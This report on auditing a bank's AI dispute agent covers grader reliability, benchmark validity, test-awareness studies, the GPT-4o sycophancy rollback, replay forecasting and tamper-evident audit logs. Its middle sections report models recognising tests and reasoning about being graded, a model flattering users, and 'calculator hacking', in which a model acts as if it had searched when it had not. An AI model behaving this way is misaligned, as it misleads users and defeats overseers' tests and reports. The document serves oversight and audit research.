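For rare errors, the grader is more useful for choosing which files people read. Suppose the agent's true error rate is 0.1%, or 10 serious errors a month. The grader flags about 208 disputes, including 8 of the 10 errors, and people read all of them. The bank is then within its tolerance if the other 9,792 disputes contain no more than 42 errors. To show this with 95% confidence, people must read about 700 of those at random and find no errors. They read about 900 files in all, and the agent has an 86% chance of passing, compared with 76% under the earlier plan of 947 random files with one error allowed. The bank also finds at least eight errors it can correct, compared with about one under the random plan. This method works even if the grader's sensitivity is unknown, but a poor grader leaves more errors in the unflagged files, which makes the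 agent more likely to fail.

When a company does rely on machine scores, it should correct them against human scores, even if the grader seems to agree well with people. Arawjo averaged the scores of six language models on 860 student essays about four topics. The averages agreed with human raters at a level researchers conventionally call "substantial". Yet a standard test on the machine scores found a significant difference in quality between topics (p = 0.0002), while the human scores for the same essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). The models had overrated essays on one topic and underrated those on another. Correcting the machine scores with 30 human-scored essays per topic removed the false finding. Arawjo also warns against adjusting a grader's instructions after looking at the cases used for the correction, because the grader will then look more accurate than it is.

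### How closely graders agree with experts

The percentage of cases on which a grader and an expert agree is a poor measure when errors are rare. The bank's grader gives the right verdict on 97.9% of disputes, but a grader that passed every file would be right on 99.5%. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa (κ), which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

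A κ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The bank's grader scores about 0.27, and the grader that passes everything scores 0. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 graders on about 541,000 judgements and found that 85% agreement on one popular benchmark corresponded to a κ of only about 0.48.

Kappa can mislead in the other direction when nearly every case gets the same label. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three annotators agreed 97% of the time on whether a legal analysis included a required step, yet kappa was 0.14. An auditor should therefore ask for the full table of counts. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) gives one for a grader that agreed with people on 88.3% of legal answers. The grader marked a sound answer wrong in 10.8% of all cases and passed a wrong answer in 0.9%. It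 was too strict, which is usually safer for a control than being too lenient.

The fairest comparison is with how well experts agree with one another. The table below draws on Akyürek and colleagues and three other studies. *FinResearchBench II* (2026) had three financial analysts and three models check 4,052 items in research reports. *FinTrace* (2026) covers AI agents that do financial tasks. *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* (2025) used nine legal experts, three for each measure.

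| Study | What they graded | κ between experts | κ between graders and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akyürek and colleagues | Finance and law answers | 0.59 | 0.54 to 0.61 |
| *FinResearchBench II* | Financial research reports | 0.62 | 0.69 |
| *FinTrace* | Final answers from finance agents | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| *Simulating Dispute Mediation with LLM-Based Agents for Legal Research* | Satisfaction with a mediated outcome | 0.34 | 0.23 to 0.36 |

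So graders do about as well as individual experts on these tasks. The last two rows slightly overstate the graders' performance, because they compare the grader with the experts' combined view, which smooths out individual mistakes. None of the four studies measured how well graders catch rare, serious errors.

A bank that checks only how well graders match people on average can also miss large gaps on safety, where its agent can do the most harm. Singh and colleagues compared GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 as graders with three human annotators on 242 retail and telecom conversations. In telecom, the models' scores for the agent's efficiency nearly matched the human scores. But on two safety measures, including one for irreversible actions, the human scores were three to six times the models' scores.

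The choice of cases affects the result too. The grader that Liu and colleagues audited had a κ of 0.04 on the contested cases and 0.42 on a random sample. Its replacement, Qwen3.6-27B, scored 0.72 and 0.94. A vendor could truthfully quote either figure for a grader, so an auditor has to ask how the vendor picked the cases.

### Order, length and a grader's own answers

Some graders compare two answers and pick the better one. The order of the answers should not affect the verdict, but it often does. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four graders on 1,200 pairs each and found that swapping the order reversed 24% to 53% of verdicts, depending on the grader. Repeating the test in the same order doesn't reveal this bias. Norman and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Flash gave very consistent verdicts even though one position won about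 62% of the time. The dispute grader avoids the problem by scoring one file at a time, but a bank that compares two versions of its agent side by side should run every pair in both orders.

The evidence is mixed on whether graders favour longer answers. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), model graders chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons and people did so in 60.2%. Norman and colleagues found almost no effect of length in any of their 21 graders. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that some models favoured padded answers while Claude favoured shorter ones. A bank can test its own grader by adding harmless filler to some of the agent's explanations and counting how many verdicts change.

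Models that grade tests may also favour their own answers. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question with the models' names hidden. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other models ranked it. Answer quality can't explain this gap, because the comparison is between rankings of the same answer. All eight models favoured their own answers, and removing the scoring guide or revealing the names made little difference.

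*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) reached a different conclusion. Some of its ten graders gave their own outputs higher scores and others gave them lower ones, and the apparent self-preference disappeared after the experimenters controlled for other differences. One possible explanation for Ansari and colleagues' result is that models give higher scores to writing in their own style. Either way, the bank has good reason to use a grader from a different model family than its agent's.

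Using several graders helps only to a limited extent, because they tend to make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), three language models judged 84 cases that a specialised grading model had confidently got wrong. They repeated the error in 218 of 252 verdicts, compared with an expected 121 or so. Liu and colleagues found that pairing their weak grader with a stronger one produced worse results than using the stronger one alone. Three strong graders reached a κ of 0.79, but only by leaving to people the 10% of cases on which they disagreed.

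### When the right answer is disputed

All these corrections treat the human verdict as the truth, and Lee and colleagues explicitly assume that people have already settled their disagreements, which they often haven't. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), all five annotators agreed on only about a quarter of the items, and the grader did worse where people disagreed. The legal experts in the mediation study agreed more on the risk of a lawsuit (κ of 0.61) than on whether the parties were satisfied (0.34). Breaking a judgement into smaller factual points can help people agree. In *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)* (2025), it raised agreement between legal reviewers on correctness by 11%.

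Suppose two reviewers read 598 of the bank's disputes and agree that 597 are sound, but only one of them considers the last a serious error. The agent then passes or fails depending on which reviewer's grade counts.

The validator should decide how to handle such cases before the test begins. Two people score each file separately, and the bank keeps both verdicts even after the scorers discuss them. A third person decides the disputed cases, as a senior annotator did for Singh and colleagues. This person should not report to the head of card disputes, who has an interest in keeping the agent running.

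The validator also needs to know why the reviewers disagreed. One of them may have overlooked a document, which a second reading can fix, or the agreed answer may itself be wrong. When Liu and colleagues checked 106 expert-written database queries from a public finance benchmark, they judged 27 faulty, and an independent annotator confirmed 23 of those. In one case, the question was about 2 September 1998, but the expert's query searched for 20 August 1997.

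Or the bank's rules may be unclear. If they allow a refund for goods that arrive "late" without saying how late, more grading won't settle whether it was an error to refund goods that arrived two days late. Whoever owns the rule has to clarify it, and the reviewers must then rescore every file it affects, including those that helped the agent pass.

Some cases will still have more than one reasonable answer. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) addresses this by comparing the spread of a grader's ratings with the spread of human ratings, instead of assigning each case one correct label. A pass-or-fail control still needs a verdict, so the bank should report the result both with and without disputed files counted as serious errors. Unless the test plan specifies otherwise, the cautious choice is to count them, even if that makes the agent fail.

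## Does passing the tests predict behaviour in use?

If the dispute agent passes its test of 598 files without a serious error, the bank has shown that the agent is within the bank's tolerance, but only on disputes like those in the test. The result may not hold for next month's customers, and reading more files of the same kind won't show whether it does. The test may measure something other than what the bank cares about, customers may bring kinds of disputes that weren't in the test, or the model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently.

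### Tests that measure the wrong thing

A test has construct validity if its score is good evidence of the quality it is meant to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reports a review by 29 experts of 445 benchmarks, which are published tests for language models. Only 53.4% of the articles presenting these benchmarks gave any evidence of construct validity, and fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Most articles defined what they measured, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested. Researchers don't agree, for example, on what "harmlessness" covers. A test can also lack construct validity when its subject is clearly defined. Examiners who ban calculators choose numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on such an exam is weak evidence of how well it handles harder numbers.

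A cruder fault is that an agent can pass some tests by doing nothing. τ-bench, a benchmark for customer-service agents, mainly checks whether the company's database ends up in the right state. In one task, a customer wants to cancel a flight and get a refund, and the agent should refuse if the ticket is non-refundable. An agent that does nothing leaves the database unchanged, so it passes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a do-nothing agent passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. Similarly, if a bank scored its dispute agent by the ledger alone, the agent would pass every case that called for a refusal even if it never answered the customer.

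Bad tests can also make a system look worse than it is. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), 4.7% of the recorded failures came from broken tasks, some of which sent agents to search engines that no longer worked.

A test may also cover only the easier part of a job. *Can LLM Agents Be Forward-Deployed Engineers?* (2026) describes 15 models that had to work out what a business customer needed and then build it. The strongest models recovered over 80% of the requirements the researchers had withheld, but only 25% of all delivery runs met the three acceptance criteria. The study covers a single business engagement, so the gap may differ in other work.

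### Cases the test lacks

Suppose 3% of real disputes are of a type missing from the test set, such as charges from a new instalment scheme, and the agent makes serious errors in a fifth of them. Its serious error rate in use is then at least 0.6%, or 60 serious errors a month, although it made none in the test.

Few outsiders can compare test results with error rates in use, because only the company that runs a system sees both. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compares them for OpenAI's GPT-5 series. One of OpenAI's standard test sets consists of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the frequency of a kind of misbehaviour in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The test set correctly predicted the direction of the change in 7 of them, about as often as guessing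 would.

A test set built from older models' failures also can't include a failure that first appears in the new model. GPT-5.1, for example, introduced what OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search.

### Models that recognise a test

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) gave 12 models a mixture of test transcripts and real conversations and asked which were which. It scored the answers by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real conversation. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, and in each of the three commercial families the newest model scored highest.

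Williams and colleagues found an even sharper difference when they asked GPT-5.2 to classify its own conversations. They also searched its written reasoning for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone might be overseeing or grading it.

| Where the conversations came from | Classified as a test | Metagaming in the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming (covertly working against its overseers) | 99.99% | 61.9% |
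| Tests for reward hacking (exploiting flaws in the scoring) | 100% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a programming test | 100% | 29.1% |
| AIME, a mathematics exam | 99.9% | 1.5% |

The model's reasoning suggested that it recognised the tests by obvious features of their format, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called solution.py.

Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues measured only whether models recognise a test, not whether they behave differently in it. However, they cite earlier experiments in which researchers altered the internal signals associated with test awareness and the models' safety-related behaviour changed. The direction of the change is hard to predict, because a model may behave well when it detects signs of being watched, or badly when it treats a simulation as having no real consequences. None of this work involved refund decisions, so how far it applies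 to the dispute agent is unknown.

Developers often check whether a model recognises a test by looking for statements such as "this is probably a test" in its reasoning. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compared how often the model Beam made such statements in safety tests and in real use. The rates were similar except in a test that tried to trick Beam into breaking its rules. But the report cautions that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) supports that caution, since simple statistical probes could tell test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of all six models studied.

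Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 in January 2026 and found no egregious misbehaviour. But the model mentioned being tested so often that Apollo doubted its results provided much evidence and could not reach a conclusion. Ivanov quotes this from Anthropic's published description of the model.

*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, distinguishes suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the test environment. An unlikely story about a wedding cake may make the dispute agent suspect a test, but it would do the same coming from a real customer, so the result still applies. An account in the name of "Test Customer 14" appears only in tests, so results that depend on it may not carry over to real use. A bank can look for such giveaways by mixing test files with real ones and asking the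 model to sort them. It should try several wordings of the question, because Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues found that questions chosen for one model can work poorly on another.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. OpenAI has published two accounts of the update, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025).

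The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One rewarded the model during training for answers that users gave a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the training signal that had limited sycophancy, because users sometimes prefer agreeable answers.

Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations of behaviour, which use fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small number of users who received the new version seemed to like it. Experienced model designers also talked to the new version, in what the company calls "vibe checks", and some said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. The testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI had no launch evaluation for sycophancy either, although its published guidelines for model behaviour discourage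 it and staff had been discussing the risk for a while.

OpenAI had an update with good test results, but a few experts had doubts about it. The company was swayed by trial users' positive response and released the update, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. The model was flattering people, validating their doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, to limit the harm. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

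Until then, the evaluations that could block a launch had mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI also measured hallucination (inventing facts) and deception, but mainly to track progress. It has since committed to treating hallucination, deception and problems with reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is only indirect or qualitative and the A/B results are good. It promised to add sycophancy evaluations to its launch process and said it might let volunteers try some versions early. An auditor would want to see a launch that OpenAI has since blocked on these grounds.

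The test results were reassuring, but the concerns that nobody had measured proved correct. The trial involved real users with real questions, and neither account suggests that the model recognised a test. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI measured the wrong thing. Its A/B tests include thumbs-up ratings among their measures, and training had just rewarded the model for earning them, so the trial could show that people liked the answers but not whether the answers were good for them.

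OpenAI described this single case afterwards and has not disclosed how often its testers felt uneasy about updates that turned out well, so the case doesn't show that expert unease should always prevail. Still, a tester's unease deserves different treatment from a developer's confidence, which gives an auditor nothing to check. The unease may point to something that nobody has measured. If a tester at the bank thinks the dispute agent has become too eager to please, the bank can take a few days to count how often the agent pays customers who have no case but argue persistently.

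### Singapore's assurance pilot

OpenAI tested its own model, but a pilot in Singapore had outside firms test companies' applications. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority, launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025. According to the foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), the pilot brought together 17 organisations that had deployed generative AI and 16 specialist testing firms. Some had already chosen a partner, and the foundation matched others. Each application had to be live or about to go live, and the tester had to test all of it, not just the underlying model or the company's paperwork. Standard Chartered took part with an application that drafts emails to wealth-management clients. Only three applications used a language model to direct an agent's work.

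The most common difficulty was finding suitable test data, which 13 of the 17 reported. Few had usable historical records, and realistic, unusual or hostile cases took a lot of work to write. Five had trouble with confidentiality or security, and three could not get repeatable results. Defining a good answer was also hard. A standard measure of a summary's completeness might weight every fact equally, but a summary of a colonoscopy report is useless if it omits the number of polyps.

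Because of such problems, some testers checked intermediate steps. Changi General Hospital uses an application that summarises medical reports and recommends follow-up. Softserve, which tested the application, compared the facts the model extracted with a doctor's version, then used ordinary code to work out what the medical guideline recommended for those facts. A bank could similarly check that the dispute agent has read the purchase date correctly and leave the deadline calculation to ordinary code.

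Most testers used only a few hundred cases, too few to show that a system meets a tolerance as strict as the dispute agent's. Catching a 0.01% failure at least once with 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000 independent prompts. A guest article in the pilot's report claims that about 10,000 are enough, but that many would have only a 63% chance of catching it.

The pilot's organisers chose not to see the results, so we cannot tell from the pilot whether the tests predicted behaviour in use. Its successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, opened on 7 July 2025. OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) describes engagements of up to three months that end in a published case study. Under the rules in AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), the test results stay confidential and participants receive no certification. By May 2026, the sandbox had supported tests of 30 applications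 in 14 sectors, according to the AI Verify Foundation.

AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?* reports that participants in the pilot asked for standards under which two testers of the same system would reach the same result. Participants also wanted testers to be accredited, and Singapore announced an accreditation programme in May 2026. Accreditation can show that testers are competent, but they still need realistic cases.

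### Replaying real conversations

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes one way for companies to get realistic test cases from their own records. Staff take recent conversations, remove identifying details and delete the old model's last answer from each. The new model writes a replacement, and an automated grader checks it for misbehaviour. The share of bad answers is used to forecast how often the model will misbehave after release.

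Williams and colleagues tested replay on about 1.3 million conversations. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. Replay correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 for the older test set. It also largely avoided the problem of models recognising tests, as GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of the replayed conversations as tests, close to the 5.4% for real ones.

The method's forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better overall than assuming that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model, though they were usually better where rates changed substantially. In the worst case, the researchers forecast 1.7 instances of calculator hacking per 100,000 answers and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of the largest errors to differences between the replay software and the live system. OpenAI says the method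 can't measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages.

Agents are harder to replay because they act. A bank can't let an untested version pay March's refunds a second time, so the test needs a simulated payment system. In a separate experiment with 120,000 of OpenAI's internal coding sessions, a second language model simulated the responses of the agent's tools. With access to the original session, the code and past tool responses, it produced sessions that another model could barely tell from real ones. Nobody has shown that this works as well for payments. Replay also covers only one answer at a time. If the new dispute agent asks for a receipt and the old one never did, the recorded conversation doesn't contain the customer's reply.

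Outside auditors rarely have access to a company's conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) instead replayed about 100,000 public conversations from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts were within a factor of about three on average, but the errors were about 37 times larger for the failures most closely tied to agents' work. An auditor of the dispute agent would therefore need the bank's own files.

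### Trials without effect and staged release

A bank can also run the agent on new disputes without letting it act, which is often called shadow mode. The agent records what it would do with each dispute but can't access the payment system, and a clerk who can't see its answer makes the actual decision. Reviewers then examine a random sample of the agent's decisions, including some where it agreed with the clerk, since both may be wrong. At 10,000 disputes a month, 598 arrive in about two days, but the bank should draw its sample from at least a full month in case disputes differ between paydays and holidays.

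Shadow mode uses current cases and harms nobody, but because customers respond to the clerk rather than the agent, the bank can't learn whether people would argue with the agent's refusals or whether fraudsters would find a story that it accepts. Garcia-Lorite and Merino point out that some failures may emerge only from interactions that nobody considered before launch, and recommend continuing checks and controls while a model is in use.

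Staged release lets the agent act, but only on a few disputes at first. If it starts with 5% of them, it settles 500 a month. If its serious-error rate is then 5%, ten times the tolerance, about 25 customers a month would be affected, instead of 500 under full release. This is slow, since 598 disputes take about five weeks to arrive. It can also miss some attacks, because a fraudster who submits the same false story 20 times will reach the agent only once on average, and may give up before discovering that it works.

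OpenAI's A/B test was itself a small staged release, and it did not prevent the wider release. A bank that watches only customer satisfaction during the first stage could make the same mistake, because a customer who receives an undeserved refund will probably be satisfied.

### Scoring expert judgement

A remark that a model "feels off" is hard to weigh against a test result, partly because nobody can later check how accurate it was. Experts can solve this by stating their judgement as a forecast. Before launch, each tester at the bank would write down the probability of a specific event, such as "the agent will make more than 50 serious errors in its first full month". Someone outside the card department would store the answers where nobody can edit them, and reviewers would later determine whether the event happened.

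A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score:

(forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. A tester who gave the event a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. The bank averages each tester's scores over many forecasts and compares that average with what a simple rule would score. If one launch in ten goes badly, someone who always answers 10% will average 0.09 without knowing anything about the agent, so a tester has to average below 0.09 to show any skill.

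Williams and colleagues used their replay method to predict 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4. They finalised the predictions before looking at the figures from real use, and they reported the misses. They also disclosed that the predictions used a version of their software changed after the model's release, which an auditor should take into account.

It takes a long time to score experts on their predictions. If a bank releases a new version every month and one launch in ten goes badly, it sees about one bad launch a year, which is too few to show who can anticipate trouble. Asking experts about several outcomes at each launch, such as wrong refunds, wrongful refusals and complaints, helps, but these often rise and fall together, so each extra outcome adds less information.

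A forecast can also prevent anyone from learning whether it was right. If a tester predicts a disaster and the bank cancels the launch, nobody finds out whether the disaster would have happened. The bank can partly check the forecast by running the cancelled version in shadow mode and comparing the prediction with the serious errors that version would have made.

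## What must be recorded so that a decision can be reconstructed?

Once the dispute agent is in use, a customer will want to know why the bank refused a refund, and an incident team will want to know who else a fault affected. To answer such questions, the bank needs records of individual decisions, because test results describe how the agent behaves across many cases. These records, called an audit trail, must let an outsider reconstruct what the agent did, on what inputs and under whose authority.

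In *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) propose testing such records by whether a reviewer can reconstruct one decision from them without relying on the agent's own account. They surveyed research on AI agents that trade securities and looked for five items: inputs with their times, the agent's reasoning, the purpose and authorisation behind each order, the model version and settings, and any human intervention. The most any study recorded was three. The agent's reasoning was among the items recorded most often, although it is the weakest evidence of the five.

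### The record of one refusal

Suppose a customer complains on 4 March 2026 that an $80 kettle never arrived. The agent refuses a refund, and the customer disputes the refusal. The bank's record might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time and number | 4 March 2026, 10:42:07 to 10:42:31; record 1,118 for March |
| Identity | Agent "disputes-03", under its own login; owner: head of card disputes; customer reference 58213 |
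| Model and version | The vendor's model, version dated 15 January 2026 |
| Settings | Temperature 0.3, copied from the request that the bank's software sent |
| Instructions | Version 31, full text |
| Customer's message | "I paid $80 for a kettle on 18 November and it never came." |
| Retrieved documents | Refund rules, version 6: customers have 90 days from the charge to report missing goods |
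| Tool calls and results | Transaction lookup: $80, charged 18 November. Date calculation: 106 days. Close dispute as refused: succeeded |
| Permissions in force | May refund up to $200 or refuse; may not change credit limits |
| Approvals | None required, none given |
| Output | Decision: refuse. Letter: "You reported this after our 90-day limit." |
| Stated reasoning | "106 days is over the limit, so I should refuse." |

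On 1 March, version 7 of the bank's rules had extended the limit to 120 days, but the agent's document search still returned version 6. The refusal broke the rules in force and was a serious error. Neither the letter nor the stated reasoning reveals the error, because both follow correctly from version 6, and only the list of retrieved documents shows the cause.

Ren and colleagues describe an incident review as working backward from a failure to its cause, then forward to every decision the cause affected. Here the team would search the roughly 1,100 disputes settled since 1 March for refusals that relied on version 6, and reopen those in which a customer had reported missing goods between day 91 and day 120. If the bank had kept only its letters, someone would have to reread them all and guess which rules the agent had seen.

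Different readers need different fields.

| Field | Auditor | Customer | Incident team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time and number | Is a record missing from the sequence? | When did the bank decide? | Did the rules change before this decision? |
| Identity | Who answers for this agent? | Did a person or software decide? | Which login should we suspend? |
| Model and version | Had the bank tested this version? | – | Did errors begin with a new version? |
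| Settings | Do they match the test? | – | Did someone change them? |
| Instructions | Who approved this text? | – | Could the wording have caused the error? |
| Customer's message | Does the decision address the complaint? | Did the bank receive everything I sent? | Did the sender try to manipulate the agent? |
| Retrieved documents | Were the rules current? | Which rule did the bank apply? | Who else got a decision under the old rules? |
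| Tool calls and results | Do the facts match the ledger? | What does the bank believe about my purchase? | Did a lookup fail? |
| Permissions in force | Was the $200 limit active? | – | What else could the agent have done? |
| Approvals | Did the approver have the authority? | Has anyone reviewed my case? | Did a reviewer miss the error? |
| Output | Does the letter match the action? | What did the bank decide? | What must we correct? |
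| Stated reasoning | Do the other fields support it? | – | Where should we start looking? |

Some agents also keep notes from one case to the next. For these agents, the record of each decision must include every note the agent read. Otherwise, a false note from January could cause a refusal in March, and nothing in the March record would explain it.

### Fields that are present but wrong

A log can have every required field and still contain false or missing values. In *Replayable Financial Agents*, Khatchadourian (2026) examined records of 2,957 agent runs on invented compliance and data-repair tasks and reported several logging faults. The logs recorded a temperature of zero for Anthropic's models, but the software had never sent a temperature, so the models ran at the vendor's default. Where the decision changed between runs, the software had rewritten the logs and left the tool outputs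 empty, even though these were the cases in which a reviewer would most want to see them.

The software also entered a default decision whenever it could not find a valid one in the model's answer, and the logs did not distinguish these defaults from the model's own decisions. A dispute system with this fault might turn a garbled answer into a refusal. The bank should therefore store the exact request its software sent, the model's raw answer and the decision the software read from that answer as separate entries.

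"Model and version" is also not enough to identify a deployment. Hsu and colleagues add the surrounding software and its policies, the list of tools, the login's roles, the hosting environment, the accountable owner and when this combination was in force. A bank with 10,000 records a month can store each configuration once and put a reference to it in every record, as long as it keeps the old configurations.

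Log entries for permissions and approvals should record what was authorized and when. Tang and colleagues argue that authority should attach to one exact action and that software should check it again if circumstances change. Suppose a clerk approves a $240 refund in the morning and the shop refunds the customer at noon. If the agent pays the refund again in the afternoon, a log entry that reads "approved" is true but misleading. A better entry gives the amount, the recipient, the time of the approval and the state of the account when the agent paid.

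### Reconstruction and replay

Reconstructing a decision means establishing from records what happened, while replaying it means running the system again and comparing the result with the records. The two are nearly the same for a credit score. Replaying an agent's decision only gives evidence of what the agent tends to do, so the records are the only evidence of what it did on a particular occasion.

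A replay also needs a stated point of comparison, such as the final decision or the sequence of tool calls. In Khatchadourian's data-repair task, Claude Sonnet 4 ran three times on each of 50 cases. It reached the same decision all three times in 84% of the cases, but called the same tools in the same order in only 26%. In one case, a trade with a negative price, all three runs ended with the decision to quarantine the data. Only the first had also called a tool that refers the problem to a person, a difference that an auditor who compared only the decisions would have missed.

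A few replays can easily miss an answer that the agent gives only occasionally, so a vendor that reports "identical results on replay" should say how many it ran.

Khatchadourian distinguishes a live rerun, in which the agent calls its tools again, from a controlled replay, in which the tester supplies fixed responses. If the bank reran the kettle dispute live in December, the document search might return version 7 and the agent would probably pay. In a controlled replay, the tester could supply version 6 in some runs and version 7 in others. If the agent nearly always refused with version 6 and nearly always paid with version 7, the bank would have good evidence that the outdated document caused the error. As with replayed conversations, the tester needs a rule for what to do when the agent asks for something that isn't in the March record.

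### Why the same input gives different outputs

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after computing a score for every candidate. Even at temperature zero, where it always takes the candidate with the highest score, repeated runs on the same input often produce different text.

Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) traces the problem to rounding. Computers store these numbers with limited precision, so the order of addition can change a sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, because 0.1 is too small to register next to 10²⁰, while 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A server handles several users' requests in a batch, and the batch's size affects how the chip divides up its sums. The customer's complaint can therefore get slightly different scores depending on how busy the server is. If two candidates are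 almost tied, a tiny difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards builds on that choice.

The lab asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, the most common of which appeared 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, but at the next token 992 began to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". When the lab replaced the standard routines with ones that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical.

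*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that, besides batch size, the number and version of the graphics chips change the output. It also found that reasoning models are especially prone to this because an early rounding difference can lead to a different chain of thought.

Making outputs identical slows the system down. In the lab's own trial, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 55 with the new routines and 42 after some improvement. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reported an average slowdown of about 34% and recommended the deterministic mode mainly for debugging and reproducibility. *LLM-42* (2026) measured the effect on other users and found that the throughput of a whole batch fell by 56% when one request in it needed a repeatable answer.

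The delay may be shrinking. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoRun* that the usual approach lengthened one step of text generation from 19.4 to 88.4 milliseconds. Their alternative takes 32.6 milliseconds because it keeps the faster routines and pads every batch to the same size. A bank that ran its own model and handled 10,000 disputes a month, or about 14 an hour, could tolerate any of these delays. They matter much more to a vendor with millions of users.

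A setting labelled "deterministic" does not guarantee identical results either. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) tested such modes in two widely used server programs. With one Llama model, three of the four configurations produced identical scores in every comparison, but with a small Gemma model, all four produced mismatches. Some of these differences would be too small to change the text, but an auditor would want the bank to run the test on its own model. Even a perfect result applies only to a fixed model, chip and software version. It also doesn't show that the output is accurate, because, as Qin and colleagues point out, a program that always returned zeros would be deterministic.

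Most banks that rent a model from a vendor can't control any of this, and the model may be gone before the audit starts. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 as a preview in February 2025 and removed it from its API that July. An auditor who sampled that spring's GPT-4.5 decisions at the end of the year could not have rerun any of them on the same model. A bank can archive an open-weight model, whose files anyone may download, together with the software that runs it. For a hosted model, it should plan to reconstruct decisions from records, since it may not be able to rerun them.

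### Making alterations visible

Records are weak evidence if the people they might embarrass can edit them. Banks can make later edits detectable with a hash, a short code that software computes from a file. With SHA-256, a common method, changing a single letter of the file gives a completely different code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same code as the original.

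The hash of record n covers both the record and the hash before it:

hₙ = H(recordₙ, hₙ₋₁)

where H is the hash function. The full procedure has four steps.

1. When the logging software writes a record, it computes this hash and stores it with the record.
2. Every hour, it sends the latest hash to someone outside the bank's control, such as the external auditor.
3. It copies the records to write-once storage, which blocks any change or deletion until a set date.
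4. To check the log, the auditor recomputes every hash from the first record onward and compares the results with the copies held outside.

Suppose an employee changes "version 6" to "version 7" in record 1,118 to hide the kettle error. The record no longer matches its hash. If the employee replaces that hash too, record 1,119 no longer matches, because its own hash depends on the old one. The employee could recompute every later hash, which takes a computer less than a second for a month of disputes. The chain would then be internally consistent, but it would not match the hashes that the auditor already holds. With hourly copies, an insider has at most an hour to rewrite records undetected, a period that covers only about 14 disputes.

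A match is strong evidence that nobody has altered, removed, inserted or reordered a record since the bank sent the hash, but it doesn't show that the record was true to begin with. A hash chain would have preserved the false temperature in Khatchadourian's logs. The bank also needs the write-once copy, because the hash can show that a record has changed but can't be used to recover the original.

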